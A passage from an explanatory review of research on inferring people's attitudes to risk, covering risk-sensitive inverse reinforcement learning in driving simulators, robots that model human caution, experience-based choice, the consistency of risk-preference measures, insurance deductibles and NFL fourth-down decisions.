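This gives q = 0.4 and an average cost of 216. If the driver's envelope contained a higher probability of braking, the driver would have dropped back further, so the observation rules out everything above 0.4. It doesn't reveal the lower end of the range, because braking is the more costly outcome at 22 metres, so only the highest braking probability matters to the driver.

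A gap of 28 metres would instead rule out every probability below 0.6. A gap of 25 metres would rule out nothing. Both outcomes have a cost of 225 at that distance, so the observer learns only that the range includes 0.5. A driver who considered every probability from 0 to 1 would also choose a 25-metre gap.

The general method does the same with any finite number of disturbances, which are the things that might happen next. Let g be the list of costs of the observed action, one for each disturbance, and let v be a probability distribution over the disturbances. The learner considers every v under which the action would be the best compromise, so that a small change in the action wouldn't lower the average cost. (The condition is one-sided if the action is at its limit, such as a pedal pressed to the floor.) Among these distributions, it finds the highest average cost:

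τ′ = max g · v.

This is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. The envelope must lie in the half-space where g · v ≤ τ′, because no distribution in it can give a higher average cost than the person's worst case, which is at most τ′. That bound holds because some mixture of the person's own worst-case distributions is among those the learner considered.

The learner starts with an envelope containing every possible distribution, and each demonstration either shrinks the envelope or leaves it unchanged. If the person acts optimally and the costs are correct, the remaining envelope is always an outer bound on the true one. Before it has any data, the learner models the person as preparing for the worst possible outcome. A learner with few demonstrations is therefore cautious because its designers chose this starting point, regardless of how cautious the person is.

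The learner also can't reverse a cut. Majumdar and colleagues point out that if someone switches from risk-averse to risk-neutral driving halfway through, the method still classifies them as risk averse.

In a simulation with three disturbances and randomly generated dynamics, the outer bound closely matched the true envelope after about 20 demonstrations. Predictions of new actions were accurate after about 10.

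### When the predictions converge

Singh and colleagues proved that, with enough data, this method predicts the person's actions exactly. The theorem assumes infinitely many optimal demonstrations, in situations that come arbitrarily close to every point of a closed, bounded, convex region S. The costs must vary continuously with the situation and be strictly convex in the action. For each disturbance, the actions that cost less than any given amount must also form a bounded set. Then, for every situation x in S,

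u(𝒫∞, x) = u(𝒫, x),

where 𝒫 is the true envelope, 𝒫∞ is what remains after all the cuts, and u gives the best action under each.

The theorem guarantees correct predictions but doesn't guarantee that the learner will find the correct envelope. If the driver with the 22-metre gap never faces a different situation, every range with a top end of 0.4 will always predict the same behaviour. The guarantee also doesn't extend outside S, so a learner that has watched only gentle braking has no guarantee about an emergency stop.

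Strict convexity means that a weighted average of two different actions always has a lower cost than the same weighted average of their costs, so there is exactly one best action. Steering around an obstacle violates this condition, because passing on the left and passing on the right may both be safe while averaging the two causes a crash. Choosing between roads A and B also violates it, because there is no road halfway between them. Singh and colleagues leave open whether predictions converge in such cases, although the outer bound still holds.

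### Unknown goals and longer plans

The method can also allow for a partly unknown goal. The designers list features that might matter to the person, such as a gap that is too small or too large, and the learner has to find their weights. Its equations then contain products of two unknowns, the probability of a disturbance and the weight of a feature. Singh and colleagues treat each product as a single unknown, which keeps the program linear. Suppose the braking probability is 0.4 and the weights are 0.3 and 0.7:

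| | Gap too small | Gap too large | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader brakes | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.4 |
| Leader doesn't brake | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |

The row totals give the probabilities and the column totals give the weights. But the linear program also accepts tables that no single set of weights could produce. For example, a table with 0.30 and 0.10 in the first row and 0 and 0.60 in the second has the same totals. The separate estimates are therefore approximate, though in a simulation with three features and 200 demonstrations they clustered near the true weights.

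The separation works only if the weights are the same whatever the leader does. If a driver minds a small gap more when the leader is braking, the learner will infer that the driver considers braking more likely.

Real driving adds another difficulty, because each action affects later ones. Majumdar and colleagues divide the driving into a "prepare" phase, before the leader's next manoeuvre, and a "react" phase, just after it. While reacting, the driver knows what the leader is doing, so ordinary IRL can find the weights from the reactions alone. The learner then calculates how the driver would have reacted to the manoeuvres that didn't happen. Given these predicted reactions, each "prepare" phase provides a half-space, as before.

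The half-space method works if drivers look only one manoeuvre ahead. Singh and colleagues wanted to model drivers who look two ahead and evaluate each stage with the same one-step risk measure. Such a driver has a different plan for each manoeuvre that might come first, but the observer sees only the plan for the one that occurs. The unobserved plans make the equations non-linear, so the half-space method becomes intractable.

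They turned instead to maximum likelihood, which picks the envelope and weights that make the observed actions most probable. As under the exponential noise rule, the riskier an action is, the less likely a driver is to choose it. The designers fix the directions of the envelope's flat faces in advance, and the learner slides each face inwards or outwards. For the driving game they used eight faces, which set an upper and a lower limit on the probability of each of four manoeuvres.

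This version tolerates mistakes by the driver, but it loses both guarantees. The fitted envelope may leave out part of the true one, and there is no proof that more data will lead to the right predictions.

### Following an erratic driver

In Singh and colleagues' game, ten people used a steering wheel and pedals to follow a simulated car. The researchers described the leader as an "erratic driver" and asked participants to follow it as closely as possible while staying behind it and avoiding collisions. Every 1.5 seconds the leader chose at random to carry on, accelerate, decelerate or change lanes, with a probability of 0.1 for changing lanes and 0.3 for each of the others. Participants knew the four manoeuvres and their timing, but not the probabilities. After about a minute of practice, they drove for one minute to train the models and another to test them.

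The comparison model assumed a risk-neutral driver who knew the true probabilities, looked two manoeuvres ahead and made the same kind of random errors. The table shows how much smaller the coherent-risk model's average prediction errors were than the risk-neutral model's. A negative number means the risk-neutral model had smaller errors.

| Participant | Distance behind leader | Forward speed | Sideways position |
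|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 12.7% | 10.7% |
| 2 | 22.0% | 23.1% | 22.2% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 5.0% | −2.7% |
| 4 | 2.6% | −0.3% | 12.0% |
| 5 | 13.3% | 14.3% | 4.8% |
| 6 | 14.9% | 13.0% | 9.5% |
| 7 | 3.9% | 8.1% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 9.7% | 10.5% | 7.3% |
| 9 | 18.6% | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| 10 | 10.1% | 10.4% | 21.4% |

The distance error fell for everyone, by an average of 10.6%. The test minute was separate from the training minute, so the improvement can't be merely the result of the extra parameters overfitting the training data.

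Singh and colleagues expected little gain in the sideways results, because the main danger was a change in the leader's speed, and they describe the two models as comparable there. The sideways errors were small, at 0.19 to 0.42 metres, but the average percentage gain was 11.0%, about the same as for distance. Some of the improvement may therefore come from describing more flexibly what drivers expected the leader to do, rather than from modelling their caution about crashing.

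### Three participants

Participant 2 was the most cautious of the three drivers Singh and colleagues examined in detail. This driver stayed about six car lengths behind the leader on average and often slowed down before needing to. In the fitted envelope, the probability of the leader decelerating ranged from about 0.5 to 0.85, although the true figure was 0.3, and the probability of the leader accelerating fell in a low, narrow range.

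The coherent-risk model did best when the cars were close. At one point, when they were less than four car lengths apart, it correctly predicted that the participant would brake, with a probability of about 0.89. The risk-neutral model's predictions were spread widely and included paths that would have brought the cars even closer. The coherent-risk model did worse at four moments, all when the cars were five or six lengths apart. Twice it predicted braking about one manoeuvre too early, and the other two times it underestimated how strongly the participant would speed up or slow down. Singh and colleagues attribute these errors to slight overfitting and too little training data.

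Participant 2's range of 0.5 to 0.85 is odd for someone who is only cautious about known odds. Under CVaR, the envelope always includes the true distribution, so a cautious driver's range would stretch upwards from the true probability of deceleration, 0.3, but this range excludes it. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because a minute contains 40 manoeuvres, about 12 of which should be decelerations, and 20 or more would be rare. The participant may have overestimated how often the leader slowed down, or may have disliked small gaps more than the model allowed for.

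Participant 5 also braked early, but this driver's envelope was very different, giving deceleration a very low probability and acceleration a wide range of probabilities. Singh and colleagues describe this driver as averse to ambiguity and attribute the early braking to uncertainty about the leader's acceleration. This explains caution less clearly, since a leader that speeds up poses no danger to the car behind. The model still reduced the error in distance by 13.3%, so good predictions don't guarantee that an envelope makes psychological sense.

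Participant 4 stayed about three car lengths behind. This driver's envelope was small and close to the true probabilities, so the two models made nearly the same predictions, as they should for a risk-neutral driver.

Could a risk-neutral model do as well if it simply assigned different weights to the goals? Singh and colleagues compared the weights that each model had inferred:

| Feature | Participant 2, coherent risk | Participant 2, risk-neutral | Participant 5, coherent risk | Participant 5, risk-neutral |
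|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap too small | 0.092 | 0.047 | 0.075 | 0.188 |
| Gap too large | 0.517 | 0.559 | 0.635 | 0.231 |
| Difference in speed | 0.099 | 0.105 | 0.186 | 0.317 |
| Jerky acceleration | 0.235 | 0.233 | 0.056 | 0.062 |

For participant 2, the paper calls the two sets of weights extremely similar and concludes that changing the weights alone can't produce the better predictions. Three of the four weights are close, but the weight on small gaps, the one most relevant to collisions, is about twice as large in the coherent-risk model. For participant 5, the risk-neutral model made small gaps two and a half times as important as the coherent-risk model did, which is the distortion one would expect from leaving out caution. Each model was fitted with its own best weights, so the comparison does support adding a description of uncertainty, but it doesn't establish whether that description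 has to be a whole set of probabilities.

### What else could explain the driving

A collision in the simulator could embarrass the driver or spoil the run, but it could not injure anyone or wreck a car, so the experiment measured how people handled a mild failure.

The fitted cost function is milder still, because it has no separate penalty for a crash. In the simulator, the cars are about to collide when the measured distance x between them is 2.5 metres. Below that, the small-gap feature is log(1 + e^(2.5 − x)) − log 2, which rises gently as the gap closes. With participant 2's weights, it adds a cost of about 0.17 at a distance of zero, when the cars would already have collided. The penalty for a large gap adds about 0.37 at 25 metres, roughly this driver's usual distance. The model therefore assigns participant 2's ordinary driving more than twice the cost per moment of being in a collision.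 If the participant minded a crash much more than that, the fit may have compensated by raising the probability of braking.

The researchers also asked people to stay close to the leader and avoid hitting it, without saying how many metres of distance a collision was worth. Two drivers with the same attitude to risk might therefore have understood the task differently, with one treating safety as an absolute rule and the other thinking the point was to stay close. Skill could matter as well, since people who were slow with the pedals had good reason to leave more room.

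Participants also had to guess the probabilities while they drove, and they probably revised their guesses during the minute of training. The model assumes one fixed risk envelope throughout and can't separate the effects of these guesses from those of caution.

The risk-neutral comparison model could only use the true odds. A fairer test would add a model of a risk-neutral driver with mistaken beliefs, fitting a single probability for each manoeuvre. If participant 2 expected the leader to slow down 60% of the time, that model might have predicted the early braking equally well. Singh and colleagues also didn't compare their model with a curved utility or with prospect theory. The game is good evidence that ordinary IRL leaves out something about how people drive, but much weaker evidence that the missing part is risk aversion.

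### A danger that participants rarely saw

The earlier game, by Majumdar and colleagues, more closely resembles the problem of rare disasters. Ten participants used a joystick to follow a car that changed its behaviour every two seconds. It usually kept to its normal speed or moved sideways, and it slowed sharply only 2.5% of the time. An on-screen bar counted down to the next change, and the researchers warned participants of "significant penalties" for passing the car.

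One participant dropped well back just before each change and closed the gap again afterwards. A minute of this game has 30 changes, so the chance of no sharp slowdown in that time is 0.975³⁰, or about 47%. The participant's behaviour was still informative, because the researchers had described all the manoeuvres beforehand.

For this participant, the method inferred an envelope concentrated on high probabilities of the leader slowing down. It cut the average prediction error from 9.1 to 6.7 but still underestimated how far the participant dropped back. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that participants didn't know exactly how slow the slow setting was because they had rarely experienced it. People may therefore misjudge the size of a rare event as well as its probability, but the method assumes they know the size.

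The coherent-risk model predicted distance better than the risk-neutral model for eight of the ten participants. It was slightly worse for participant 8, with an error of 3.9 compared with 3.4, and much worse for participant 9, with 11.6 compared with 5.6. Participant 9's demonstrations had ruled out so few distributions that the envelope still included almost all of them, so the learner predicted that this participant would act almost as if preparing for the worst case. Largely because of participant 9, the average error over all ten people was only slightly lower with the coherent-risk model (5.9) than with the risk-neutral one (6.0).

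### Letting the leading car choose

Some demonstrations reveal much more than others, as the gaps of 22 and 25 metres showed. In the driving games, a random process chose the leader's manoeuvres. If the learner controlled the leading car, it could choose manoeuvres that were likely to teach it something new. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) developed a way to do this in *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

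Every useful cut removes part of the envelope from a particular direction. For each available manoeuvre, the learner considers many actions the person might take next and calculates the direction of the cut each would produce. The manoeuvre scores higher the less these directions resemble those of earlier useful cuts. The learner then picks manoeuvres at random, with probabilities that increase exponentially with their scores. The calculation doesn't require solving a linear program for every action considered.

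Chen and colleagues tested the idea on six randomly generated problems with simulated demonstrators, running each method 30 times on each problem. The active learner began making accurate predictions sooner, and its progress varied less from run to run. The original method was sometimes just as quick, but in some runs it spent many steps on demonstrations that ruled nothing out.

Their test with human drivers was much weaker. In a simulator, participants followed a car that held its speed, accelerated or decelerated for four seconds at a time. A fixed random process chose the manoeuvres, and the researchers checked afterwards which ones the active learner would have favoured. In their example, one driver kept driving fast for about four seconds while rapidly approaching the car ahead. This produced the most informative cut because it implied that the driver thought the car was unlikely to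 slow down. At that point the active learner would have chosen acceleration with a probability of 0.42, holding speed with 0.38 and deceleration with 0.20. The example shows how the calculation works, but it is not evidence that active learning would have inferred this driver's risk aversion sooner.

Chen and colleagues did not compare the two methods directly because participants tended to change their driving style from one simulation to the next "to do better". These changes make repeated measurements difficult and conflict with the assumption that each person has one fixed envelope. An active learner might make this problem worse, because a leader that brakes more often to test someone could also teach them to expect more braking.

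### Robots that expect caution

A robot that works beside people has to predict how cautious they will be, even if it isn't cautious itself. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) gave robots a model of their human partners based on cumulative prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version of prospect theory. They compared it with a model that uses only the exponential noise rule.

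The first study was an online survey of 30 people. Respondents imagined returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. Running a red light would cost them a $500 ticket, while stopping would make them late and bring a different fine. The light had either a 5% or a 95% chance of turning red. In some questions, respondents saw no probability. In others, they read the 5% figure, or read that the light had turned red for 19 of the previous 380 cars. They answered one set of questions within eight seconds and another without a time limit.

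Most people chose to stop in every condition. With a 95% chance of a red light, stopping was also best on average, and both models fitted the answers about equally well. With a 5% chance, accelerating was better on average, and only the prospect-theory model could explain why most people stopped. It did so by overweighting the chance of a red light and treating the $500 ticket as a larger loss.

The result partly follows from arithmetic, because noise alone can't explain why most people choose the option that is worse on average, as with roads A and B. The prospect-theory model also has five additional parameters, and Kwon and colleagues measured its accuracy on the same choices they used to fit it. The survey therefore shows that people departed from expected reward, but not that prospect theory correctly describes why. People may also have stopped because drivers are supposed to stop at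 yellow lights, whatever the fines.

The second task was to build a tower of cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21. A large majority of the 50 people who watched videos of both towers online preferred the stable one.

Prospect theory predicts that choice only with certain parameters. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters for gains, a 20% chance has a weight of about 0.26. The unstable tower is then worth 0.26 × 105^0.88, or about 15.7, compared with 20^0.88, or about 14.0, for the stable one. The typical student in their 1992 experiment would therefore have gambled, which fits that study's finding that people take risks on unlikely gains. Kwon and colleagues could fit the opposite choice because they estimated new parameters, whereas a robot using the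 published ones would have reached for the wrong cup.

Ten people then built towers with the real arm. After ten practice rounds, each built one tower with a robot that modelled them as maximising points on average and another with a robot that modelled them using prospect theory. Participants built the stable tower in 75% of trials. The first robot often reached for the same cup as its partner and had to change its plan. With the second robot, people finished significantly sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance. Participants also rated the work with the second robot as more efficient, although their overall preference for it fell just short of statistical significance.

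This is direct evidence that a model of human caution can be useful, even with small samples and an average sacrifice of only one point. However, the robot had to be given the points and the odds beforehand, so it didn't have to separate caution from an unknown goal. It also didn't become cautious itself. Kwon and colleagues treat their participants' choices as a bias that the robot should plan around, which they distinguish from making a robot risk averse.

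A robot could also use such a model to learn what people want. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, studied a robot moving through crowds, where collisions are rare but serious. The learner infers how much a user cares about progress, comfort and collisions from which of two robot actions the user prefers, given 50 simulated outcomes of each. When simulated users followed prospect theory, a learner that fitted both their goals and their risk attitude chose better actions than one that assumed expected utility. When the users maximised expected utility, the expected-utility learner did better because it had fewer parameters to estimate. Tung and colleagues leave tests with people to future work, so it is unclear which learner would work better for real pedestrians.

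### Recent studies of drivers

Several recent studies use larger or more natural records of driving, but they usually make caution part of the driver's goal. *HAD-Gen* (2025) groups drivers into cautious, normal and aggressive types by how much of their driving is high-risk, then infers a separate reward function for each type. The aggressive drivers' rewards favoured abrupt lane changes and short gaps to the car ahead. These rewards could help a simulator produce varied traffic. But liking short gaps is different from being willing to take risks, and the two would lead to different behaviour if a new braking system made short gaps safe.

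Studies of driving on real roads often measure how dangerous a situation seems. Feng and Cheng, in *Modeling driver risk perception and response mechanism based on psychological field theory*, used the highD recordings of natural traffic to fit a model of perceived danger and drivers' responses to it. *Risk appetite-enhanced game-theoretic approach for modelling mandatory lane-changing behaviour* uses prospect theory to describe how drivers merging onto a freeway trade time saved against safety. Its "risk appetite" combines the curvature of the value function, extra sensitivity to safety losses, and the relative weights of time and safety. This combination may predict merging well, but it doesn't separate how much drivers value safety from how they treat uncertainty.

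A study's design can also remove the uncertainty altogether. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) recorded ten pairs of people driving small vehicles next to each other and inferred their goals with ordinary IRL. When scoring a driver's options, the learner used the partner's actual path over the next three seconds. This kept errors in predicting the partner from distorting the inferred goals. But it also meant that the modeled drivers knew exactly what their partner would do, so the model could not represent their attitude to risk. If a driver left extra room in case the partner swerved, the learner would infer that the driver liked extra room.

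Planning further ahead can also look like caution. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) reanalyses data from 47 people who played a highway game in which faster driving earned points more quickly and a collision ended the run. Its model allows planning horizons from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. A risk-neutral player with a short horizon may speed towards a slower car because the crash lies beyond that horizon. With a longer horizon, a risk-neutral player will slow down sooner because a crash would stop them from scoring.

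## Behavioural studies of gambles, insurance and football

Fitting one α to a person assumes that their risk aversion is consistent over time and across situations. Singh and colleagues inferred each driver's risk aversion from a minute of training data, and didn't test whether the drivers would drive as cautiously a month later or be as careful with their savings. Psychologists and economists have studied this kind of consistency for decades. Their results bear on whether people have a stable level of caution that a machine could learn, and whether it extends to rare disasters.

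### Learning the odds by experience

Researchers usually tell people the odds of a gamble, but a commuter has to learn how often a road jams by driving on it. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) tested whether learning the odds from experience changes what people choose. They gave 100 students in Haifa pairs of gambles. Half read a description of the outcomes and odds. The others saw two unlabelled buttons, and each click showed one outcome drawn at random from that button's gamble. Clicking was free, and they could do it as often as they liked before making one choice for real money, at two cents a point.

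In four of the six problems, the alternative to the gamble was a sure gain or loss. The table shows how many students gambled:

| Gamble | Sure alternative | Gambled after reading the odds | Gambled after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 | 36% | 88% |

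The 10% chance of losing 32 resembles road B, with its rare jam. Most students who read the odds paid to avoid it, and most who sampled did not. In all four problems, sampling made the rare outcome count for less. (When there is an 80% chance of winning or losing 4, the rare outcome is getting nothing.)

One reason is that the students sampled very little. The median was 15 clicks per problem, or about seven per button, and seven draws have a 48% chance of missing a one-in-ten outcome. Small samples also tend to understate rare events even when they include some. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a one-in-ten outcome, about 392 will see it less often than expected and 323 will see it more often. All 12 students who saw the loss of 32 less often than expected gambled, compared with six of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected. Recent draws also predicted choices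 better than early ones, which further reduces the influence of rare events because they are unlikely to be among the last few draws.

The effect has held up, though it depends on the problem. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Choices made after reading about the options differed from those made after sampling them by 9.7 percentage points on average. The difference was about 20 points when one option was safe and nearly disappeared when both were risky. In problems with a safe option, the difference was larger for rarer outcomes. When people chose when to stop sampling, they never saw at least one of the possible outcomes in 36% of trials.

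It is less clear whether people also discount the rare events they do see, which might reflect their attitude to risk instead of a false belief. Barron and Ursino (2013) argue in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that sampling error isn't the whole explanation. Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues (2016) disagree, reporting in *The reversed description-experience gap* that the gap reverses once they control for biases in what people sampled. Wulff and colleagues found that a gap remained in five of six problems even when people had seen roughly the true frequencies. But of the 32 analyses they collected of how people weight experienced frequencies, 12 reported underweighting and 14 overweighting. Small samples are therefore the best-supported cause, and other causes are still disputed.

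### What experience does to demonstrations

Most demonstrations come from people who learned the odds by experience. For example, a driver with α = 0.5 who has met one jam in twenty trips on road B thinks the chance of a jam is 5%. At those odds, the road's CVaR is 5 + 0.05 × 40/0.5 = 9 minutes, so the driver chooses it over the certain 10 minutes. A learner that models the driver as using the true odds of 10% will infer that α is at least 0.8, and so overestimate the driver's tolerance of risk.

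If someone told this driver that the road jams on one morning in ten, the driver would take road A. Questionnaires like those of Cheng and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues state the odds, so a person may appear more cautious in them than in a recording of their driving. A learner could avoid the error by using the frequencies that the driver has experienced, but it would need a record of every earlier trip and of anything the driver had heard from neighbours or the news.

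The bias is worst for catastrophes, which hardly anyone experiences directly, though people do hear about them in other ways. In an example from Hertwig and colleagues, parents can read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccine. A doctor knows the same figure but has also seen many vaccinated children, none of whom had a seizure. The parents and the doctor may disagree about the vaccine even if they have the same attitude to risk. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) extends this distinction between description and experience to dangers such as pandemics and climate change.

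### Different measures of the same person

Even if everyone knew the odds, a learner would still need people's caution to carry over from one kind of decision to another. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin a day of tests with 39 measures of risk taking. In 22 of them, people described their own attitudes, such as whether they generally take or avoid risks. Eight counted self-reported risky activities such as smoking and gambling. The other nine came from behavioural tasks, mostly played for money, such as choosing between lotteries or deciding how far to pump up a simulated balloon.

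Participants' results on different tasks were barely related, with an average correlation of 0.08 between two tasks (0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement). When Frey and colleagues ranked participants by their average position across the tasks, the result looked almost the same as if they had assigned the ranks at random. The tasks' average correlation with people's descriptions of themselves was only 0.06, and with their reported risky activities 0.03.

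Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found much the same on a far larger scale in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, using 358 measures from long-running surveys with 579,114 respondents. The average correlation was 0.17 across all pairs of measures and about 0.1 or less between measures of different kinds.

| | Self-described attitude | Reported activities | Behavioural tasks |
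|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with measures of the same kind, Frey and colleagues | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Correlation with measures of the same kind, Bagaïni and colleagues | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Correlation with the same measure six months later, Frey and colleagues | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Reliability, Bagaïni and colleagues | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Reliability here is the share of the differences between people that isn't random error, so a reliability of 0.25 means about three quarters of the differences in a typical task are random error. The six-month figures come from a subsample of 109 people.

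Noise alone doesn't explain why the tasks disagree. To correct a correlation for noise, researchers divide it by the geometric mean of the two measures' reliabilities. For two tasks with a correlation of 0.08 and reliabilities of 0.46, the corrected correlation is only about 0.17. Bagaïni and colleagues found that reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed.

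People do seem to have a stable attitude to risk. Frey and colleagues extracted a general factor, a single score that captures what the measures have in common, as intelligence researchers do with test scores. People's scores six months apart had a correlation of 0.85. The factor accounted for a good deal of the variation in how people described themselves and in the activities they reported, but for little or none of the variation in their task results.

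A vague question such as "Are you generally willing to take risks?" may do better than a carefully designed gamble with real money because people can answer it from years of remembered episodes, which averages out the accidents of any one occasion. A gambling task records a few minutes of behaviour in an unfamiliar format. It may measure arithmetic skill as well as caution, its layout may prompt a particular strategy, and the sums may be too small for participants to care about.

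Frey and colleagues cite a meta-analysis from the neighbouring field of impulsivity, in which people's ratings of their own impulsivity had a correlation of about 0.5 with ratings by others who knew them, compared with about 0.1 for behavioural tasks. This is evidence against the idea that self-reports agree because people repeat the same flattering or mistaken picture of themselves. But stable self-reports don't necessarily predict behaviour well. *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* (2026) separates how attracted people are to risk from how often they take risks, and finds that a general attitude predicts that frequency poorly.

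This is awkward for inverse reinforcement learning, because its demonstrations resemble the tasks more than the questionnaires. More data from the same task would reduce noise, but would measure caution only in that task. By the standard formula for averaging repeated measurements, nine independent repetitions of a task with a reliability of 0.25 give an average with a reliability of 0.75. If different tasks correlate at 0.08, measuring whatever they share with a reliability of 0.75 would take about 35 different tasks. A year of observing someone drive may therefore give a very good estimate of their caution on the road but little information about how they would invest.

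### What insurance deductibles reveal

Insurance records show choices people made with their own money. A deductible is the part of a claim that the customer pays before the insurer pays anything, and choosing a lower deductible means paying a higher premium. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2012), in *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, studied 4,170 American households that had bought both car and home insurance from one company. Each household chose separate deductibles for collisions, other damage to the car, and the home. The average chances of a claim within a year were about 7%, 2% and 8%, respectively.

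A household that pays a lot for a low deductible may have a curved utility function, so that a large loss hurts disproportionately, or it may act as if claims were likelier than they are. Barseghyan and colleagues could separate these explanations because each menu offered more than two deductibles. They write Ω(μ) for the probability on which a household acts when the true probability is μ, and r for the curvature of its utility. To a good approximation, a loss of x dollars lowers utility by x + (r/2)x². If we ignore the small effect of curvature on the premium itself, the most that the household will pay to reduce its deductible from D to d is

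Ω(μ) × [ (D − d) + (r/2)(D² − d²) ].

Suppose that the chance of a claim is 5% and a household will pay up to $55 to lower its deductible from $1,000 to $500. At the true odds, a risk-neutral household would pay only $25. Two explanations fit equally well, but they disagree about how much the household would pay for a further reduction from $500 to $250:

| Explanation | Ω(0.05) | r | $1,000 to $500 | $500 to $250 |
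|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted odds | 0.11 | 0 | $55 | $27.50 |
| Curved utility | 0.05 | 0.0016 | $55 | $20 |

Distorted odds raise both maximum prices in the same proportion, but curvature raises the first more because it matters most when the loss is large. The ratio of the two prices therefore determines r, and r and either price together determine Ω. Because nobody observes these prices in practice, Barseghyan and colleagues inferred them from the deductibles that households chose at different premiums. They allowed for random errors because a single household often chose inconsistently across its three policies.

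In their main estimates, households acted as if a 2% chance of a claim were 8%, a 5% chance 11% and a 10% chance 16%. These distortions generally affected choices more than the curvature of the utility function did, and this held when they let households differ and when they changed the function's form. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013) reached the same conclusion in the published version. Distorted odds also avoid an implausible implication of explaining the choices by curvature alone. By the reasoning behind Rabin's theorem, a household with a constant r of 0.0016 would refuse a coin toss between losing $450 and winning any sum.

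The data can't show whether households misjudge the odds of a claim or know them and give them extra weight, so Barseghyan and colleagues use "probability weighting" for both. The difference would matter to a machine buying insurance for a household, because a misjudgement wouldn't justify the higher premium. The company's menus didn't state the odds, so households might have been expected to rely on experience and underweight claims. They may have overweighted them instead because a form with questions about accidents brought accidents to mind.

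People may buy a lot of insurance because they are strongly risk averse or because they are likely to need it. In *Inferring Risk Perceptions and Preferences using Choice from Insurance Menus*, Starc, Ericson and colleagues (2016) show how choices from menus can separate these two causes without claims data, and without assuming that people's beliefs are accurate.

### From deductibles to disasters

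The estimates fall on a straight line, and in each case the household acts as if a claim were six percentage points more likely than it is. The curve that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to their students' choices about losses gives similar weights in this range, but the line and the curve diverge at the probability of a disaster.

| True probability | Weight estimated from deductibles | Weight from Tversky and Kahneman's curve |
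|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 17% |
| 5% | 11% | 11% |
| 2% | 8% | 6% |
| 0.01% | 6% if the line continues | 0.17% |

At a probability of one in 10,000, the weights differ by a factor of about 35. Claims this rare had almost no influence on the estimates, so we can't tell from the deductibles which extension is right, or whether people ignore such events.

Some people seem to ignore rare disasters, or at least act as if they do. Many households on flood plains have no flood insurance, even where governments have subsidised it. A house with a 1% chance each year of $100,000 in flood damage has an average loss of $1,000 a year. If its owners added six percentage points to that chance, as households seem to for car accidents, they would pay up to $7,000 for full cover. If they instead turned down a policy at $1,200, a learner that assumed they knew the true chance of a flood would infer that they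 have almost no aversion to risk, or even enjoy it.

Owners may also decline the policy because they are short of cash or expect the government to compensate them after a flood. If they expect the government to cover half the damage, the $1,200 policy protects them against an average loss of only $500. They may also think that floods are much rarer than they are. At a 1% annual risk, a family has about a 90% chance of living in the house for ten years without a flood, so its experience would mislead it just as small samples misled the students in Haifa. Conversely, if a subsidy cut the price to $700, even a risk-neutral owner with accurate beliefs should buy the policy, so buying it would not be evidence of risk aversion.

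These explanations concern prices and beliefs, and none requires households to be risk-seeking. A learner with only a list of who bought insurance would have to guess which one applied. It would help to know what each household thought its risk was and what aid it expected, but insurers do not record either.

### Going for it on fourth down

Professional sport provides public records of experts making repeated, high-stakes decisions. In American football, a team has four attempts, called downs, to advance ten yards, and it loses the ball if it fails. On fourth down, the coach usually plays safe by kicking, either with a punt, which gives the ball away but far down the field, or with a field goal attempt, which is worth three points if it succeeds. The riskier choice is to "go for it" and try to gain the remaining yards. Statistical studies since the 1970s have found that coaches kick too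 often.

Sandholtz, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, asked what attitude to risk would make coaches' fourth-down decisions optimal. They used data from the 2014 to 2022 National Football League seasons. Each state in their model specifies which team has the ball, the down, the position on the field and the yards needed for a first down. They valued each possible result of a fourth-down decision in points, adding any immediate score to the average lead that a typical team would go on to gain from the new position.

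They assume that a coach compares options by one quantile of this value. For a quantile τ, the coach looks at the value that an option fails to exceed with probability τ, and picks the option for which it is highest. A coach with a low τ judges each option by one of its worse results. With four yards to gain, 38 yards from the opponent's end zone, punting is best at low values of τ, then a field goal, then going for it. The learner tries each τ from 0 to 1 and keeps the value that minimises

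(1/N) × number of decisions that differ from the best choice under τ,

where N is the total number of decisions.

A quantile of the value corresponds to value at risk, so it doesn't reflect how bad the results below it are. A low τ can therefore show that coaches attend to bad outcomes, but not how much worse an outcome would have to be before they made a different decision.

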